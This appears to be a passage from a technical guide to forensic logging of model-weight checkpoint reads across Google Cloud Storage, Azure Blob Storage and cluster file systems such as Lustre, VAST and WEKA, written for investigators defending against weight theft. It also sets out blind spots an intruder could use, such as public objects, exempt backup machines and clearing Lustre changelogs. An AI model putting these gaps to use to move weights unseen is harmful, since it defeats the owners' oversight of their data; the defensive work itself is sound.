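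The user agent can partly make up for the missing request ID. Log samples in Rizzo's *Detecting and Hunting for Cloud Ransomware Part 2*, published by the security company Panther, show that Google's command-line tools include an `invocation-id` in the user agent. This ID appears to identify one run of a command. If the usage log keeps the same text, the investigator can group all the requests from that run in both logs. Matching the ID alone is better than matching the whole text, because the audit samples end in `,gzip(gfe)`, which the usage log might not include. Other software may not send such an ID, and an intruder can change it.

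Even so, the investigator often can't match individual requests across the two logs. The requests for the 25 pieces of shard 12 have the same object, address and user agent, and if the tool fetches the pieces in parallel, their times overlap. This doesn't matter if one principal made all the requests, because the total is the same however the investigator matches them.

Matching entries between the audit log and the usage log can be ambiguous when two principals read the same shard from the same address at the same time. Suppose an intruder on the training machine uses a second service account while the job is loading, and neither program sends an invocation ID. The usage log has 50 successful requests for the shard, and the audit log shows that the intruder's account made 20 of them. If every response was 200 MB, the intruder received 4 GB. If the sizes varied, the investigator can only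 conclude that the intruder received at least the total of the 20 smallest responses and at most the total of the 20 largest.

That calculation assumes one record per request in each log. A newer read method in Google Cloud's API lets a client run several reads at once over a single connection. Google's logging documentation doesn't explain how many entries such a connection produces, so a team that uses this method should check with a test download before it has to rely on the counts.

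### Mitiga's complaint

In an advisory published on 1 March 2023, the cloud security firm Mitiga argued that Google's storage logs were too vague for investigating data theft. It showed that five kinds of access, ranging from viewing a file's metadata to copying the file to an outside server, all appeared in the audit log as the same object-get event.

Mitiga described an attack that takes advantage of this. An intruder takes over an identity in the victim's organization, gives it permission to write to a bucket in the intruder's organization, and runs a single copy command. The victim can see little of the permission change, because the intruder makes it in their own organization. The copy looks like any other read, and a busy bucket can have thousands or millions of those. Veronica Marinov, who wrote the advisory, told Dark Reading's *What Happened in That Cyberattack?* that an investigator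 couldn't tell whether someone had downloaded an object, viewed its contents or only looked at its metadata.

Google replied that this was not a vulnerability. According to Help Net Security's *Google Cloud Platform allows data exfiltration without a (forensic) trace*, its spokesperson also said there was "no exfiltration risk", but added that Google was examining the "forensics gap". Google had a fair case for rejecting the word "vulnerability", because the attack requires an identity that can already read the bucket. But Mitiga hadn't called it one either. It had complained that a victim couldn't work out afterwards what an intruder had taken, and Google's reply didn't resolve that problem.

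Google and Mitiga worked out several ways to reduce the risk. VPC Service Controls let a customer set a perimeter around its Google services and restrict communication across it, which can block a copy to an outside bucket. Google records blocked requests by default in Policy Denied audit entries, though it may hide part of the caller's email address. Organization restriction headers limit requests from the customer's network to approved organizations. A proxy at the edge of the network enforces this, so the headers won't stop an intruder who uses stolen credentials from a machine outside the network.

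For customers with neither control, Mitiga suggested searching for reads and listings at unusual times, in unusual numbers, or from unusual identities or addresses. The number of requests is a weak signal for checkpoints, because a routine restart can produce millions of them. Finally, Mitiga recommended that customers restrict access to the storage and consider removing permissions to read or transfer data.

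### What the logs show now

Google's current documentation answers the most serious part of the complaint. When a client copies an object with a rewrite operation, the entry for the read includes a `destination` field with the bucket that received the data. In Rizzo's sample, the field contains the project, bucket and object name of the copy. If an intruder copied shard 12 to an outside bucket, the relevant part of the entry might look like this, again with invented values:

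```json
"methodName": "storage.objects.get",
"metadata": {
  "requested_bytes": 5000000000,
  "destination": "projects/outside-project/buckets/outside-bucket/objects/model-00012-of-00200.safetensors"
}
```

Mitiga's sample had no such detail, so Google may have added the field since 2023. A copy produces two entries, one for the read and one for the write. Google writes Data Access entries to the project that owns the data, so if an intruder copies an object to their own bucket, the victim's project should have the read entry and the intruder's project the write entry. The victim's entry includes the destination, so investigators can search for every object-get event whose destination is outside the company.

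Rizzo's sample also has a `requested_bytes` field, which Google's page on storage audit logs doesn't describe. The sample shows the field only for a copy. If ordinary downloads have it too, an investigator wouldn't need the usage log to add up the bytes each principal requested. A client can request more than it receives, so the total would be an upper limit on the bytes received.

As on S3, if an intruder downloads a shard and then uploads it elsewhere, the victim's logs contain only an ordinary read entry, which has no `destination` field.

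Detailed audit logging mode adds the parameters in each request's address and body to the audit logs, along with details of the response. It leaves out credentials, encryption keys and the object's contents. Google Cloud offers the mode as an organization policy and recommends it to firms that must meet certain financial record-keeping rules. Google doesn't guarantee the extra information, and in rare cases the details may be empty.

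This mode adds fairly little to the record of a read, because the ordinary entry already includes the bucket and object names. The most useful addition would be `alt=media`, which distinguishes a download from a metadata request. Google says that it logs query parameters but doesn't mention this one, so a customer would need to run a test to confirm that it appears. If a client requests a particular version of an object, the log may also include the version number. That would help identify which weights were read when a training run keeps replacing them under the same key.

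The byte range of an ordinary web request is in an HTTP header. Google's list of what detailed audit logging mode records doesn't include headers, so the range probably won't appear in the audit log. The list doesn't include a count of bytes delivered either, so investigators still need the usage log for that.

Some of Mitiga's five kinds of access may never be distinguishable in a storage log. A person viewing a file and a program saving it to disk both receive its bytes, and the storage service can't detect what happens to them afterwards. Mitiga cited S3 as the better example, but the caption to its S3 samples lists viewing metadata, downloading and reading under GetObject.

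### Reads that the audit log misses or leaves unnamed

Audit logs don't record access to public objects. Google treats an object as public if its permissions include `allUsers` (anyone) or `allAuthenticatedUsers` (anyone signed in to a Google account). An intruder who can change a bucket's permissions could therefore make it public and read the shards without creating any Data Access entries. The Admin Activity log would record that change, but it doesn't record permissions set on an object during its creation. So an intruder could make a public copy of a shard, and the only audit evidence would be the entries for the copy operation.

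Usage logs cover public objects and give the caller's IP address and the bytes sent for each request. The audit log records failed anonymous requests to a private bucket. The forum post mentioned above shows such entries from February 2026, with the IP address and user agent of a caller who tried to list a bucket and was refused.

If someone signs in to a Google account and downloads an object in a browser, but outside the Google Cloud console, Google redacts both `principalEmail` and `callerIp` from the audit entry. Google suggests usage logs for these cases. They should provide the IP address and the number of bytes downloaded, but they don't identify the user. If an employee downloaded a shard this way, the investigator would have to trace the IP address through other records, such as the company's VPN logs.

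Some redacted entries are routine. Google also hides the caller in the audit entries it creates when it writes usage logs to their destination bucket, so an investigator can exclude that bucket when looking for reads of a checkpoint.

Reads by AI applications may need a separate search. In April 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage release notes* announced the general availability of a server that lets AI applications and agents read objects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Google's MCP servers write their own Data Access entries under a service name ending in `/mcp`, and customers turn on these entries through a separate setting.

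### Labelling reads with custom audit headers

A training team can make its own reads easier to recognize by adding custom audit headers to its requests. Any header that begins with `x-goog-custom-audit-` appears in the audit entry, with or without detailed mode. For example, a job could send these two:

```
x-goog-custom-audit-job: run-7-restart-3
x-goog-custom-audit-range: 0-199999999
```

Each request can have up to four such labels. A label's name can have up to 64 characters, including the 20 in the prefix, and its value can have up to 1,200. A job number and a byte range easily fit, so the audit log can contain the range even though Google doesn't record it on its own.

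The labels could also supply the missing request ID. Google's XML API, one of its interfaces for storage requests, accepts labels as query parameters. Usage logs include every query parameter, so a label with a unique value for each request should appear in both logs and let an investigator match their entries exactly. A team would need to test this method before relying on it, and it works only for requests from software that adds the label.

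Google doesn't check that a label is true. An intruder on a training machine could copy the label of a real job, so an investigator should compare the labels with the job scheduler's records. A missing label can also be a clue, as with custom parameters on S3.

### Signed URLs

As on S3, a signed URL on Google Cloud contains the time of signing and the number of seconds it stays valid. It also includes the account that signed it. In Google's example, a service account signed a URL at 18:13:09 UTC on 26 October 2018, and the URL was valid for 900 seconds. Usage logs include the whole URL, so they should contain these details when someone uses a signed URL. This is one of the few cases in which a usage log can be used to identify a principal, though only the signer.

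The audit entry probably names the signing account too, because the request uses that account's permissions. In the ordinary entry, the read may look as if the account made it directly. Detailed mode leaves out the signature, but if it keeps the other parameters, they would show that the request used a signed URL.

Custom labels work with signed URLs if the signer includes them when creating the link. A company could put each recipient's name in that person's link, and changing the label would invalidate the signature. If a link leaked, the label in the audit log would show whose link it was, and the usage log would show the IP addresses it was used from.

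## Azure Blob Storage: resource logs and shared access tokens

Azure Blob Storage records the requester and the size of a read in the same log entry, so investigators don't have to match two logs as they do on Google Cloud. The entry can also include the byte range, which neither AWS nor Google documents for ordinary reads. But when a client reads with a shared key or a signed link, the entry doesn't identify the user.

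Azure calls an object a blob and keeps containers in a storage account, which has its own keys and settings. The customer turns on resource logs by creating a diagnostic setting, and Azure then logs each request as `StorageRead`, `StorageWrite` or `StorageDelete`. If the customer sends the logs to Log Analytics, Microsoft's service for searching logs, all three kinds appear in one table, `StorageBlobLogs`.

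### One GetBlob record

Suppose an engineer signs in and uses AzCopy, Microsoft's command-line copying tool, to download shard 12 in 8 MiB pieces. The log entry for the first piece would look roughly like this, with invented values and many fields left out.

```
TimeGenerated        2026-08-14T02:11:08Z
OperationName        GetBlob
StatusCode           206
StatusText           Success
ObjectKey            /exampleweights/checkpoints/run-7/step-40000/model-00012-of-00200.safetensors
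CallerIpAddress      10.0.4.17:50122
UserAgentHeader      AzCopy/10.30.0
ResponseBodySize     8388608
AuthenticationType   OAuth
RequesterObjectId    aaaaaaaa-0000-1111-2222-bbbbbbbbbbbb
RequesterUpn         engineer@example.com
AuthenticationHash   B3CC9D...
```

The `GetBlob` operation returns an object's contents. Microsoft's *Storage Analytics logged operations and status messages* lists separate names for metadata requests, `GetBlobProperties` and `GetBlobMetadata`, so Azure avoids the confusion between metadata requests and content reads that Mitiga complained of on Google Cloud. A search for `GetBlob` can miss reads made through Azure Data Lake Storage, a file-system interface to the same service, which are logged as `ReadFile`.

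A successful read with a signed link has the status text `SASSuccess`, not `Success`. *Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and P, 2025), a guide on Microsoft's security blog, gives a sample query for reads and writes that keeps only `Success`, so an investigator who copies it could miss every read made with a leaked link. Filtering on the status code (200 or 206) instead avoids the problem.

`ObjectKey` gives the storage account, container and key. If a training run keeps replacing its old weights with new ones under the same key, two fields listed in Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* help show which weights the reader got. `etag` identifies the version of the object that was returned, and `lastModifiedTime` gives the time it was last changed.

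The caller's address includes a port number and may be private. In Pathak (2025), *Azure Storage Account access logs CallerIpAddress is showing Private IP Address*, a Microsoft moderator told a customer that the log shows the private address of the machine or firewall when traffic stays inside Azure. Microsoft also says that Azure services in the same region as the storage account reach it from private addresses. So an address like the one above could belong to a training machine or another Azure service, and the investigator needs a list of the company's own addresses to tell which.

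The user agent includes the program's name for reads made with AzCopy or Storage Explorer, Microsoft's desktop program for browsing storage. For reads through the Azure portal, it shows an ordinary browser. The *Cloud forensics* query that keeps only `Success` also labels everything that isn't AzCopy or Storage Explorer as the portal, so it would mislabel a thief's Python script.

`ResponseBodySize` is the number of bytes that the storage service wrote in its response. If the connection broke, the client may have received fewer bytes, and the status code may be `Unknown`.

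Microsoft's reference calls the byte range field `downloadRange`. For the first piece of shard 12 it would be `bytes=0-8388607`, and for the last, `bytes=4999610368-4999999999`. With these ranges, an investigator can distinguish a program that fetched all 597 pieces from one that fetched the first piece 597 times, which isn't possible with the S3 logs. Field names may differ in Log Analytics, so a team should check in advance that its table includes the range. The log has no field for the object's full size, so the investigator has to get it elsewhere, for example from a blob inventory, a report that lists a container's objects with their sizes.

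### Reads that name no user

The identity fields depend on how the client proved that it could read the object.

| Authentication type | Requester's object ID | Requester's name (UPN) | Authentication hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth, a person | Present | Usually present | Hash of the sign-in token |
| OAuth, a managed identity | Present | Empty | Hash of the sign-in token |
| Account key | Empty | Empty | Which key, and its hash |
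| Ordinary SAS | Empty | Empty | Signing key and its hash, plus a hash of the signature |
| User delegation SAS | Not documented for reads | Not documented for reads | Hash of the delegation key, plus a hash of the signature |
| Anonymous | Empty | Empty | Empty |

OAuth means that the client signed in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. The object ID identifies the principal. The user principal name, or UPN, looks like an email address and is easier to recognize, but Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* recommends relying on the object ID. The UPN doesn't appear for user-assigned managed identities, which Azure gives to machines and software, or for some requests from another organization's directory.

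Entries for OAuth reads can also contain the ID of the role assignment that allowed the read. Azure's activity log, which covers management events, shows who made that assignment. This helps when an intruder uses a compromised account to give a second account access to the weights. Azed and colleagues work through such a case, in which the second account reads three files.

None of this helps with account keys. Each storage account has two, and either one gives full access to everything in the account until somebody replaces it. The log entry for a read made with a key shows `key1` or `key2` and a hash of the key, which is the same for everyone who holds it. In the older Storage Analytics logs, the requester account name for an authorized request is just the name of the storage account, so it doesn't identify who used the key either.

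An ordinary SAS is even harder to trace. Its creator signs it with an account key on their own computer, so no log records its creation, as with presigned URLs on S3. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that even in the Azure portal, the browser downloads the account key and signs the SAS locally. Reads with the SAS don't appear in Entra's sign-in logs either, because the client never signs in.

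Azure doesn't log the creation of an ordinary SAS, so investigators can't compare a suspicious read with the logs of the token's creation, as Elastic's investigation guide *Azure Storage Blob Retrieval via AzCopy* suggests. The guide also suggests searching the activity log for access to the account keys. This is more useful because nobody can sign an ordinary SAS without a key, but someone who saved the key earlier doesn't need to fetch it again. The activity log also records changes to the setting that permits account keys, so an intruder who turns it on leaves a record.

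### Links that start with a named request

A user delegation SAS is easier to trace to its creator, who signs it with a temporary key that they must request from Azure under their Entra identity. Azure logs the request as `GetUserDelegationKey`, and Azed and colleagues show that the entry includes the requester's name. The token lasts at most seven days, so the request should have been made no more than about a week before the read.

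The `GetUserDelegationKey` entry shows that somebody requested a key, which they could then have used to sign any number of links. If three engineers requested keys in the same week, the investigator has three candidates. A read's authentication hash includes a hash of the delegation key, but it is unclear whether the `GetUserDelegationKey` entry also records that hash. A team could test this by creating one link and checking the log.

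The name may also belong to a program. Hauer (2025), in *Unable to replicate the SasSignature SHA256 in Azure Blob diagnostic audit logs*, described a service that uses a managed identity to create links for its users. The request for the delegation key would identify only that service, so Hauer needed to match each link to the user who received it.

### Following one link through the log

Azure logs a SHA-256 hash of each SAS signature instead of the signature itself, because anyone who could read the log could otherwise reuse the links. The hash is a fixed-length value that anyone with the signature can calculate, but recovering the signature from the hash is impractical. The three reads below used ordinary SAS links, and their hashes are shortened.

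```
02:11  10.0.4.17      shard 12  key1(5E1F...),SasSignature(A7C0...)
02:40  198.51.100.8   shard 13  key1(5E1F...),SasSignature(A7C0...)
03:02  203.0.113.25   shard 14  key1(5E1F...),SasSignature(91BB...)
```

The first two reads came from different addresses but used the same link. The third used a different link, signed with the same account key. To trace the first link, an investigator would work as follows:

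1. Copy the value inside `SasSignature(...)` from the suspicious read.
2. Search for every entry with that value, whatever its address or operation. The results show which shards the link delivered and where people used it. Any listings among them may show how the reader found the shards.
3. Collect links from places where the company might have exposed one, such as code repositories, chat channels and download scripts.
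4. Take the text after `sig=` in each link and undo the URL encoding, so that `%2B` becomes `+` and `%3D` becomes `=`. Calculate the SHA-256 hash of the resulting text and compare it with the log.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Hauer got a matching hash only when he used the decoded signature as text, which agrees with the instructions in Microsoft's best practices. Microsoft's field reference describes the value as a hash of the SAS token, but hashing the whole token didn't produce a match. Neither did hashing the full address or converting the signature from text to raw bytes first.

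A match shows which link the reader used. If the company gave each recipient a different link and kept a list of the hashes, as Microsoft suggests, the match also shows who received that link, though that person may have passed it on.

The query below does the second step for every SAS link at once. It lists the bytes each link delivered from each object and the addresses that received them.

```kusto
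StorageBlobLogs
| where TimeGenerated between (datetime(2026-08-14) .. datetime(2026-08-15))
| where OperationName == "GetBlob" and StatusCode in ("200", "206")
| where AuthenticationType in ("SAS", "DelegationSas")
| extend LinkHash = extract(@"SasSignature\((.*?)\)", 1, AuthenticationHash)
| extend Address = tostring(split(CallerIpAddress, ":")[0])
| summarize BytesRead = sum(ResponseBodySize), Requests = count(),
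            Addresses = make_set(Address) by LinkHash, ObjectKey
```

*Cloud forensics* has a similar query, but it covers only user delegation links and omits the extracted hash from its results. Use of one link from several IP addresses doesn't prove a leak, since a job on 64 machines may share a link.

### Sessions that change their authentication type

A single log entry can be misleading about which credential the reader held. Azed and colleagues found that when someone connects Storage Explorer with an account key, the log records the authentication type as `AccountKey` for the first operations, such as listing the containers, but as `SAS` when the person then downloads a file.

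The intruder has the account key, which opens every container in the account and can sign new links. The earlier listing reveals this, but an investigator who looks only at the downloads would conclude that a signed link had leaked, and might spend days searching repositories for it. The investigator should therefore check all requests from the same address and program shortly before the download. The hash of the account key should also be the same in the listing and download entries, though a match alone doesn't distinguish one holder of the key from another.

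A change of authentication method during a session can sometimes help identify who read the data. Azed and colleagues also show a session that begins with OAuth and continues with SAS. The log entries for the reads in such a session contain no user identity, but the OAuth entries at the start do.

### Server-side copies

Microsoft's *Storage Analytics log format* shows that one copy request produces three entries, `CopyBlob`, `CopyBlobSource` and `CopyBlobDestination`, with the same request ID. In the samples, all three have a response size of zero, so a query that adds up bytes won't find the copy even if it includes these operations. For current versions of the service, the entries have the status 202, which means Azure accepted the request but doesn't show that the copy finished.

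In those samples, the source's address is in the object key of the `CopyBlobSource` entry. A newer query from Microsoft looks for it in `Uri`, so an investigator should check both. That query runs on the destination account's log. If the destination belongs to the intruder, the victim can't see those entries.

Microsoft's *Use AzCopy to copy blobs between Azure storage accounts with network restrictions* describes a different method, which AzCopy uses for copies between accounts. The client sends the destination account a `PutBlockFromURL` request for a block of the object, and the destination account fetches that block from the victim's account with `GetBlob`. The victim's log should therefore show `GetBlob` entries from private Azure addresses that change over time. Microsoft's field reference lists no field for the account that received the data, so the entries may look like reads by an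 ordinary Azure service.

When the source account has a firewall, the destination's first attempt to fetch a block fails with a 403 error, and the destination then tries again on the client's behalf. A refused request followed immediately by a successful one for the same block might therefore suggest a copy.

An intruder can also copy the weights within the victim's account and download the copy. Microsoft warned in October 2025 that intruders could turn on static website hosting and copy files into the `$web` container, which stays public even if the customer has disabled anonymous access to the account. The log would show a copy and then anonymous reads of the new objects, so a search limited to the checkpoint's original object names would miss the download.

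### The 38 TB that Microsoft's AI researchers exposed

Microsoft's own AI researchers published an ordinary SAS link that had most of these problems. Their GitHub repository, `robust-models-transfer`, gave an Azure URL for downloading image-recognition models. In June 2023, researchers at Wiz found that the SAS token in the URL gave access to the whole storage account, which also held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations, passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

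The token also allowed its user to overwrite and delete files. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have put malicious code into the models, because loading a file in their format can run code. The storage account was private, so an administrator checking its public-access settings would have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers first published the token on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, they extended the date to 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. Microsoft's scanning system had already detected the link, but the company had wrongly marked it as a false positive.

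Microsoft (2023) said that the exposure involved no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, and its investigation concluded that there was "no risk to customers". These findings concern what the account contained. Microsoft didn't say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the token to read the private files, or whether it could have determined this from the account's logs.

If resource logs had been on throughout, investigators could have used the signature hash to find the reads. The hash would not have separated legitimate readers from intruders, because everyone who followed the repository's instructions used the same link. The object keys would have been more useful for that, because a person who wanted the models had no reason to list the account's containers or read a workstation backup. Any such entry with the token's hash would deserve attention. Investigators would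 need to search for two hashes, since changing the expiry date changes the signature. `PutBlob` entries with either hash would show whether anyone had replaced a model.

For each suspicious read, the log could have recorded the time, the file, the number of bytes, the IP address and the client software, but not the reader's name. If nobody had turned on logging before June 2023, only Azure's automatic metrics would remain, and those don't list the files people read.

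## Parallel file systems, caches and mounted buckets

Suppose a copying process downloads the example checkpoint to a shared file system at 2:11 a.m., and over the next two weeks forty jobs, three engineers and an intruder read the copy. The bucket's log shows only the download. Investigators would need the file system's own access logs to find the intruder, and that logging is usually off by default.

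The bucket's log does help date the copy. Nobody could have read the copy before the download at 2:11 a.m., so any earlier suspicious activity on the cluster must have involved something else.

### How Lustre serves a read

Lustre keeps file names and permissions on metadata servers and the files' contents on separate data servers. To read shard 12, a machine first sends a metadata server a request to open the file. The server checks the permissions and returns a list of the data servers that hold each part of the file. The machine then reads the parts directly from those servers and notifies the metadata server when it closes the file.

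The metadata server can record who opened which file, but it can't count the bytes read because they don't pass through it. The data servers can count the bytes they send, but Lustre's built-in statistics total these by job and don't list the files.

### What a changelog records

A Lustre changelog is a journal of events on a metadata server. The Lustre operations manual (2017) lists 25 record types. The ones below are the most useful for investigating reads.

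| Record type | Event | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| CREAT | Somebody created a file | Yes |
| RENME, RNMTO | Somebody renamed a file | Yes |
| HLINK | Somebody gave a file a second name | Yes |
| UNLNK | Somebody removed a file | Yes |
| OPEN | Somebody opened a file | No |
| CLOSE | Somebody closed a file | Yes |
| NOPEN | Lustre refused to open a file | No |
| ATIME | A file's last-access time changed | No |
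| GXATR | Somebody read a file's extended attribute (extra metadata) | No |
| HSM | An event in Lustre's archiving feature | Yes |
| MARK | Usually, a change in the changelog's own status | Yes |

With the default settings, a changelog can show when the copy of the checkpoint appeared and when somebody deleted it, but not who opened it in between. CLOSE records probably don't show this either. *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (Buisson, 2017), a set of slides from the storage company DDN, lists the patches that made changelogs usable for auditing. One is titled "record CLOSE if OPEN was recorded", which suggests that an ordinary read leaves no CLOSE record when OPEN records are turned off.

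Once somebody has turned on OPEN, the record for shard 12 would look roughly like this, with invented values:

```
8120 10OPEN 02:14:31.510728296 2026.08.14 0x1 t=[0x200000401:0x2:0x0]
ef=0x7 u=1017:1000 nid=10.0.4.17@tcp m=r--
```

The line begins with the record number, the type, the time, the date and some flags. `u` gives the numeric user and group IDs, `nid` is the network address of the machine, and `m` shows that the user opened the file for reading. No field gives the number of bytes read, so a program that read only the shard's header would leave the same record as one that read all 5 GB.

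The record also has no file name. `t` is the file identifier, or FID, which Lustre can translate into a path. If the file no longer exists, the investigator can look for an earlier CREAT record with the same FID, because CREAT records include the name. An audit archive should therefore keep both types of record.

Some of the manual's sample records have another field, `j`, with values such as `cp.500`. This appears to be the job identifier that Lustre also uses for its statistics, which in this example combines the program's name and the user's ID. Depending on the cluster's settings, it might contain the scheduler's job number instead.

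The user ID is limited evidence of who read a file. By default the client machine supplies it, so anyone with root access to that machine can use any user ID. The network address is harder to fake, and scheduler records may show who was assigned the machine at the time.

Lustre also deliberately omits many opens from its changelog. If a user opens a file again in the same mode before closing it, the changelog records only one OPEN. It also records only the user's last CLOSE. This is meant to stop a job with thousands of processes from flooding the log, and the manual calls the loss of audit information insignificant.

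That may be true for a medical archive, the manual's example, where each doctor has a user ID. On a training cluster, many jobs can run under one service account. If a job under user 1017 has shard 12 open and an intruder with the same user ID opens it too, the intruder may leave no record. Working from a different machine might not expose the intruder either, because the rule as the manual states it depends on the user and group and doesn't mention the machine. Likewise, a job on 64 machines might leave one OPEN record with one machine's address, even if the other 63 also read the shard.

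Lustre also limits records of refused opens, by default to one per user and file every 60 seconds. Administrators can exempt groups of machines from auditing by setting `audit_mode` to 0, and the manual suggests doing this for backup machines because they generate many records. Backup machines can usually read everything, so an intruder on an exempt one could copy the whole checkpoint without leaving an entry in the changelog.

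### How changelogs are read and cleared

Turning on OPEN records isn't enough, because Lustre writes no changelog until somebody registers a changelog user. This "user" is a program that consumes the records, such as an archiving or mirroring tool, rather than a person. Setting up an audit on a file system named `train` involves these steps:

1. On the metadata server, run `lctl set_param mdd.train-MDT0000.changelog_mask=ALL` to include every type of record.
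2. Run `lctl --device train-MDT0000 changelog_register`. Lustre replies with an ID such as `cl1`.
3. Read the new records with `lfs changelog train-MDT0000` and save them somewhere else.
4. Run `lfs changelog_clear train-MDT0000 cl1 8120` to tell Lustre that `cl1` has finished with every record up to number 8120.

These commands apply to one metadata target, the storage behind a metadata server. A large file system may have several, and an administrator who runs them for only the first will miss opens of files on the others.

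*Distributed Lustre activity tracking* (2015) explains that changelog records stay on the metadata server's disks until every registered reader has acknowledged them. Lustre then deletes them. A cluster that has had a changelog for years may still hold only the last few minutes of it, because a mirroring tool clears each record as soon as it has used it. Older records survive only if a program has been saving them elsewhere.

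An investigator who finds a changelog running can immediately register another user. Lustre will then keep new records until that user clears them, though they take up disk space. The `changelog_users` parameter lists the registered users, each one's position in the log and how long it has been idle.

An intruder with administrator access to the metadata server can remove evidence in the same way. Deregistering a user clears all its records, and Lustre deletes any that no other user needs. In the manual's example, deregistering a user leaves a MARK record, so an unexplained MARK in a saved log is worth investigating.

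A patch posted by Simmons lets each Lustre changelog user have a name and its own choice of record types. Lustre combines all users' choices with the server's setting to decide what to record. An audit program can request OPEN records under a recognizable name such as `cl13-watcher`, but it has to choose the record types when it registers.

### Counting bytes with job statistics

Lustre's job statistics, or jobstats, can partly make up for the missing byte counts. When a process reads a file, the client machine sends a job identifier with the request, and the data server adds the bytes to that job's total. Jobstats are off by default. On a cluster that uses the Slurm scheduler, an administrator can set `jobid_var` to `SLURM_JOB_ID` so that Lustre takes the job number from that environment variable.

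Suppose a changelog shows that user 1017 opened all 200 shards in job 48213, and the data servers' totals for that job add up to 1 TB. This is good evidence of a full read but not proof, because the totals don't list files. The job might have read a few shards many times, or read other files. The totals can also be too low. If the client machine still has a shard in memory from an earlier read, it can read the shard again without requesting it from the data servers.

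Programs on login machines run outside the scheduler, so they have no job number. The Lustre manual recommends setting `jobid_var` to `procname_uid` there, which combines the program's name and the user's ID. If user 1017 copied the checkpoint with the copying tool rclone, the copy would appear as `rclone.1017`. An intruder can rename the program or change the environment variable that supplies a job number, so neither identifier is reliable on its own.

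By default, Lustre drops a job's statistics after ten minutes without activity, so they will be gone before most investigations begin unless a monitoring program has been collecting them regularly.

### Storage Scale, VAST and WEKA

IBM Storage Scale, formerly Spectrum Scale and GPFS, is another parallel file system for large clusters. An administrator turns on its file audit log for each file system, as IBM's *mmaudit command* describes, and can choose which events to record and how many days to keep them. The log covers access through network protocols and direct access on the cluster's machines, even by root, according to IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging*. Each record includes the file's path and the machine's name, so, unlike on Lustre, the investigator doesn't have to translate an identifier.

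IBM's file audit logging has nine event types, including OPEN and CLOSE, but none for reads. An OPEN record doesn't prove that anybody read the file's contents. According to IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions*, an OPEN record can be produced by `cat`, which reads the file, or by `mmlsattr`, which lists its attributes. A team should check whether the CLOSE records in its version include a byte count, as they do in some other storage systems. On Dell's OneFS, for example, a close event gives the number of reads and the total bytes read since the file was opened, according to Dell's *List of Isilon Audit Payload Values*.

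Storage Scale's log has had some serious gaps. IBM's *Requirements, limitations, and support for file audit logging*, written for version 5.0.5, states that the log omits events on machines running SUSE's enterprise Linux or a non-Linux operating system. IBM's *FILE AUDIT LOGGING UNABLE TO LOG EVENTS FROM NON-FILE SYSTEM MANAGER NODES* describes a worse bug, in which the log recorded only events from the machine managing the file system. The machines running a job usually don't have that role, so the log could appear normal while missing nearly all the reads of a checkpoint. IBM has closed the problem as a program error, but investigators looking at old logs should find out which version was running.

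VAST Data and WEKA both sell storage systems to companies that run AI clusters. VAST can record the reads themselves and the number of bytes in each. According to VAST Data's *Audit Log Record Attributes*, a record can also include the client's IP address, the user ID, the path and the protocol. As on S3, no field gives the position of the bytes in the file.

VAST records reads only if the customer enables the Read Data category. VAST Data's *How To Audit DB Query Guide* recommends starting with the categories for creating, deleting and modifying files, and adding reads "deliberately" because they produce so many records. A customer who enables only the recommended starting categories will have no reads in the audit log.

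Linux machines often read files over NFS, a common network protocol, in pieces of up to 1 MiB. If VAST writes one record for each read, a 5 GB shard produces 4,769 records and the whole checkpoint produces 953,800. VAST's web interface returns at most 1,000 rows per query, according to VAST Data's *Auditing*, so an investigator would need one of the programming interfaces to add up the bytes.

The default retention period for audit logs is one hour, according to VAST Data's *Configuring Global Auditing Settings*. If a customer turned on auditing but kept that default, the record of a theft at 2 a.m. would be deleted before staff arrived in the morning. By default, the logs also omit user names and identify users only by numeric ID.

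VAST can serve the same data through NFS and through an S3-compatible interface. The log records an NFS read as `READ` and an S3 read as `GET_OBJECT`, or perhaps `GetObject` on some versions. An investigator should list the operation names that appear in the log before searching it, because a query with the wrong spelling returns no rows and no error.

WEKA's auditing is also off by default. The customer turns it on for the whole system and then for individual file systems. In WEKA's *Audit and forwarding management*, the `read` category covers only directory listings, so the customer has to choose `open` to find out who opened a shard.

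A WEKA record can include the client's address and host name, the user ID, the full path and the type of access, but it has no byte count. WEKA logs the first time a file is opened. To save work, it logs later opens only when the type of access changes or the file moves between processes. An intruder who uses a separate copying program should therefore appear in the log, but repeated opens by the same program may not.

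WEKA adds the path when it exports the record, shortly after the operation. If someone renames the parent directory in that interval, the record has the new path, so the inode number is a safer way to track the file. The snapshot field is also worth checking, because an old checkpoint may survive in a snapshot after someone deletes the original. The field is 0 for the live file system, and any other value means the user opened a file in a snapshot.

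WEKA sends its records to an outside system such as Splunk or an S3 bucket. If records may have been lost, it sends a `LOST_AUDIT` record with the estimated start and end of the gap. Lustre's manual describes 25 record types, but none that reports lost records. An hour with no logged opens is weak evidence that no files were opened if the log was broken during that hour.

| | Lustre changelog | Storage Scale | VAST | WEKA |
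|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | No | No | No |
| Setting needed to find readers | OPEN | OPEN | Read Data | `open` |
| Gives bytes read? | No | Check the version | Yes | No |
| Leaves out some repeated opens? | Yes | Check the version | Records reads instead | Yes |
| How long records last | Until every consumer clears them | A set number of days | One hour by default | Depends on the receiving system |

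### What auditing costs

Buisson measured the overhead of Lustre's changelogs on a test system with one metadata server and 32 client machines. Reading 10,000 files added 20,000 records (2.3 MB) to the log, presumably one OPEN and one CLOSE per file. As a rule of thumb, he suggests allowing 125 bytes per record. At that rate, one full read of the example checkpoint would add 400 records, or about 50 KB. Reading it directly from S3 with the default tools would produce 119,400 CloudTrail events.

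Speed was the bigger problem. All 32 clients working at once saturated the metadata storage, and with auditing on, the changelog file became the bottleneck. For workloads with many metadata operations, Buisson suggested putting the changelogs on a separate device or in memory.

Loading a checkpoint opens a few hundred large files and spends most of its time reading them, so it isn't that kind of workload. But a job that reads many millions of small images is one, and it may use the same file system. Because the changelog settings described above can't be limited to one directory, a team that wants to record opens of its checkpoints with little overhead could keep them on a separate file system.

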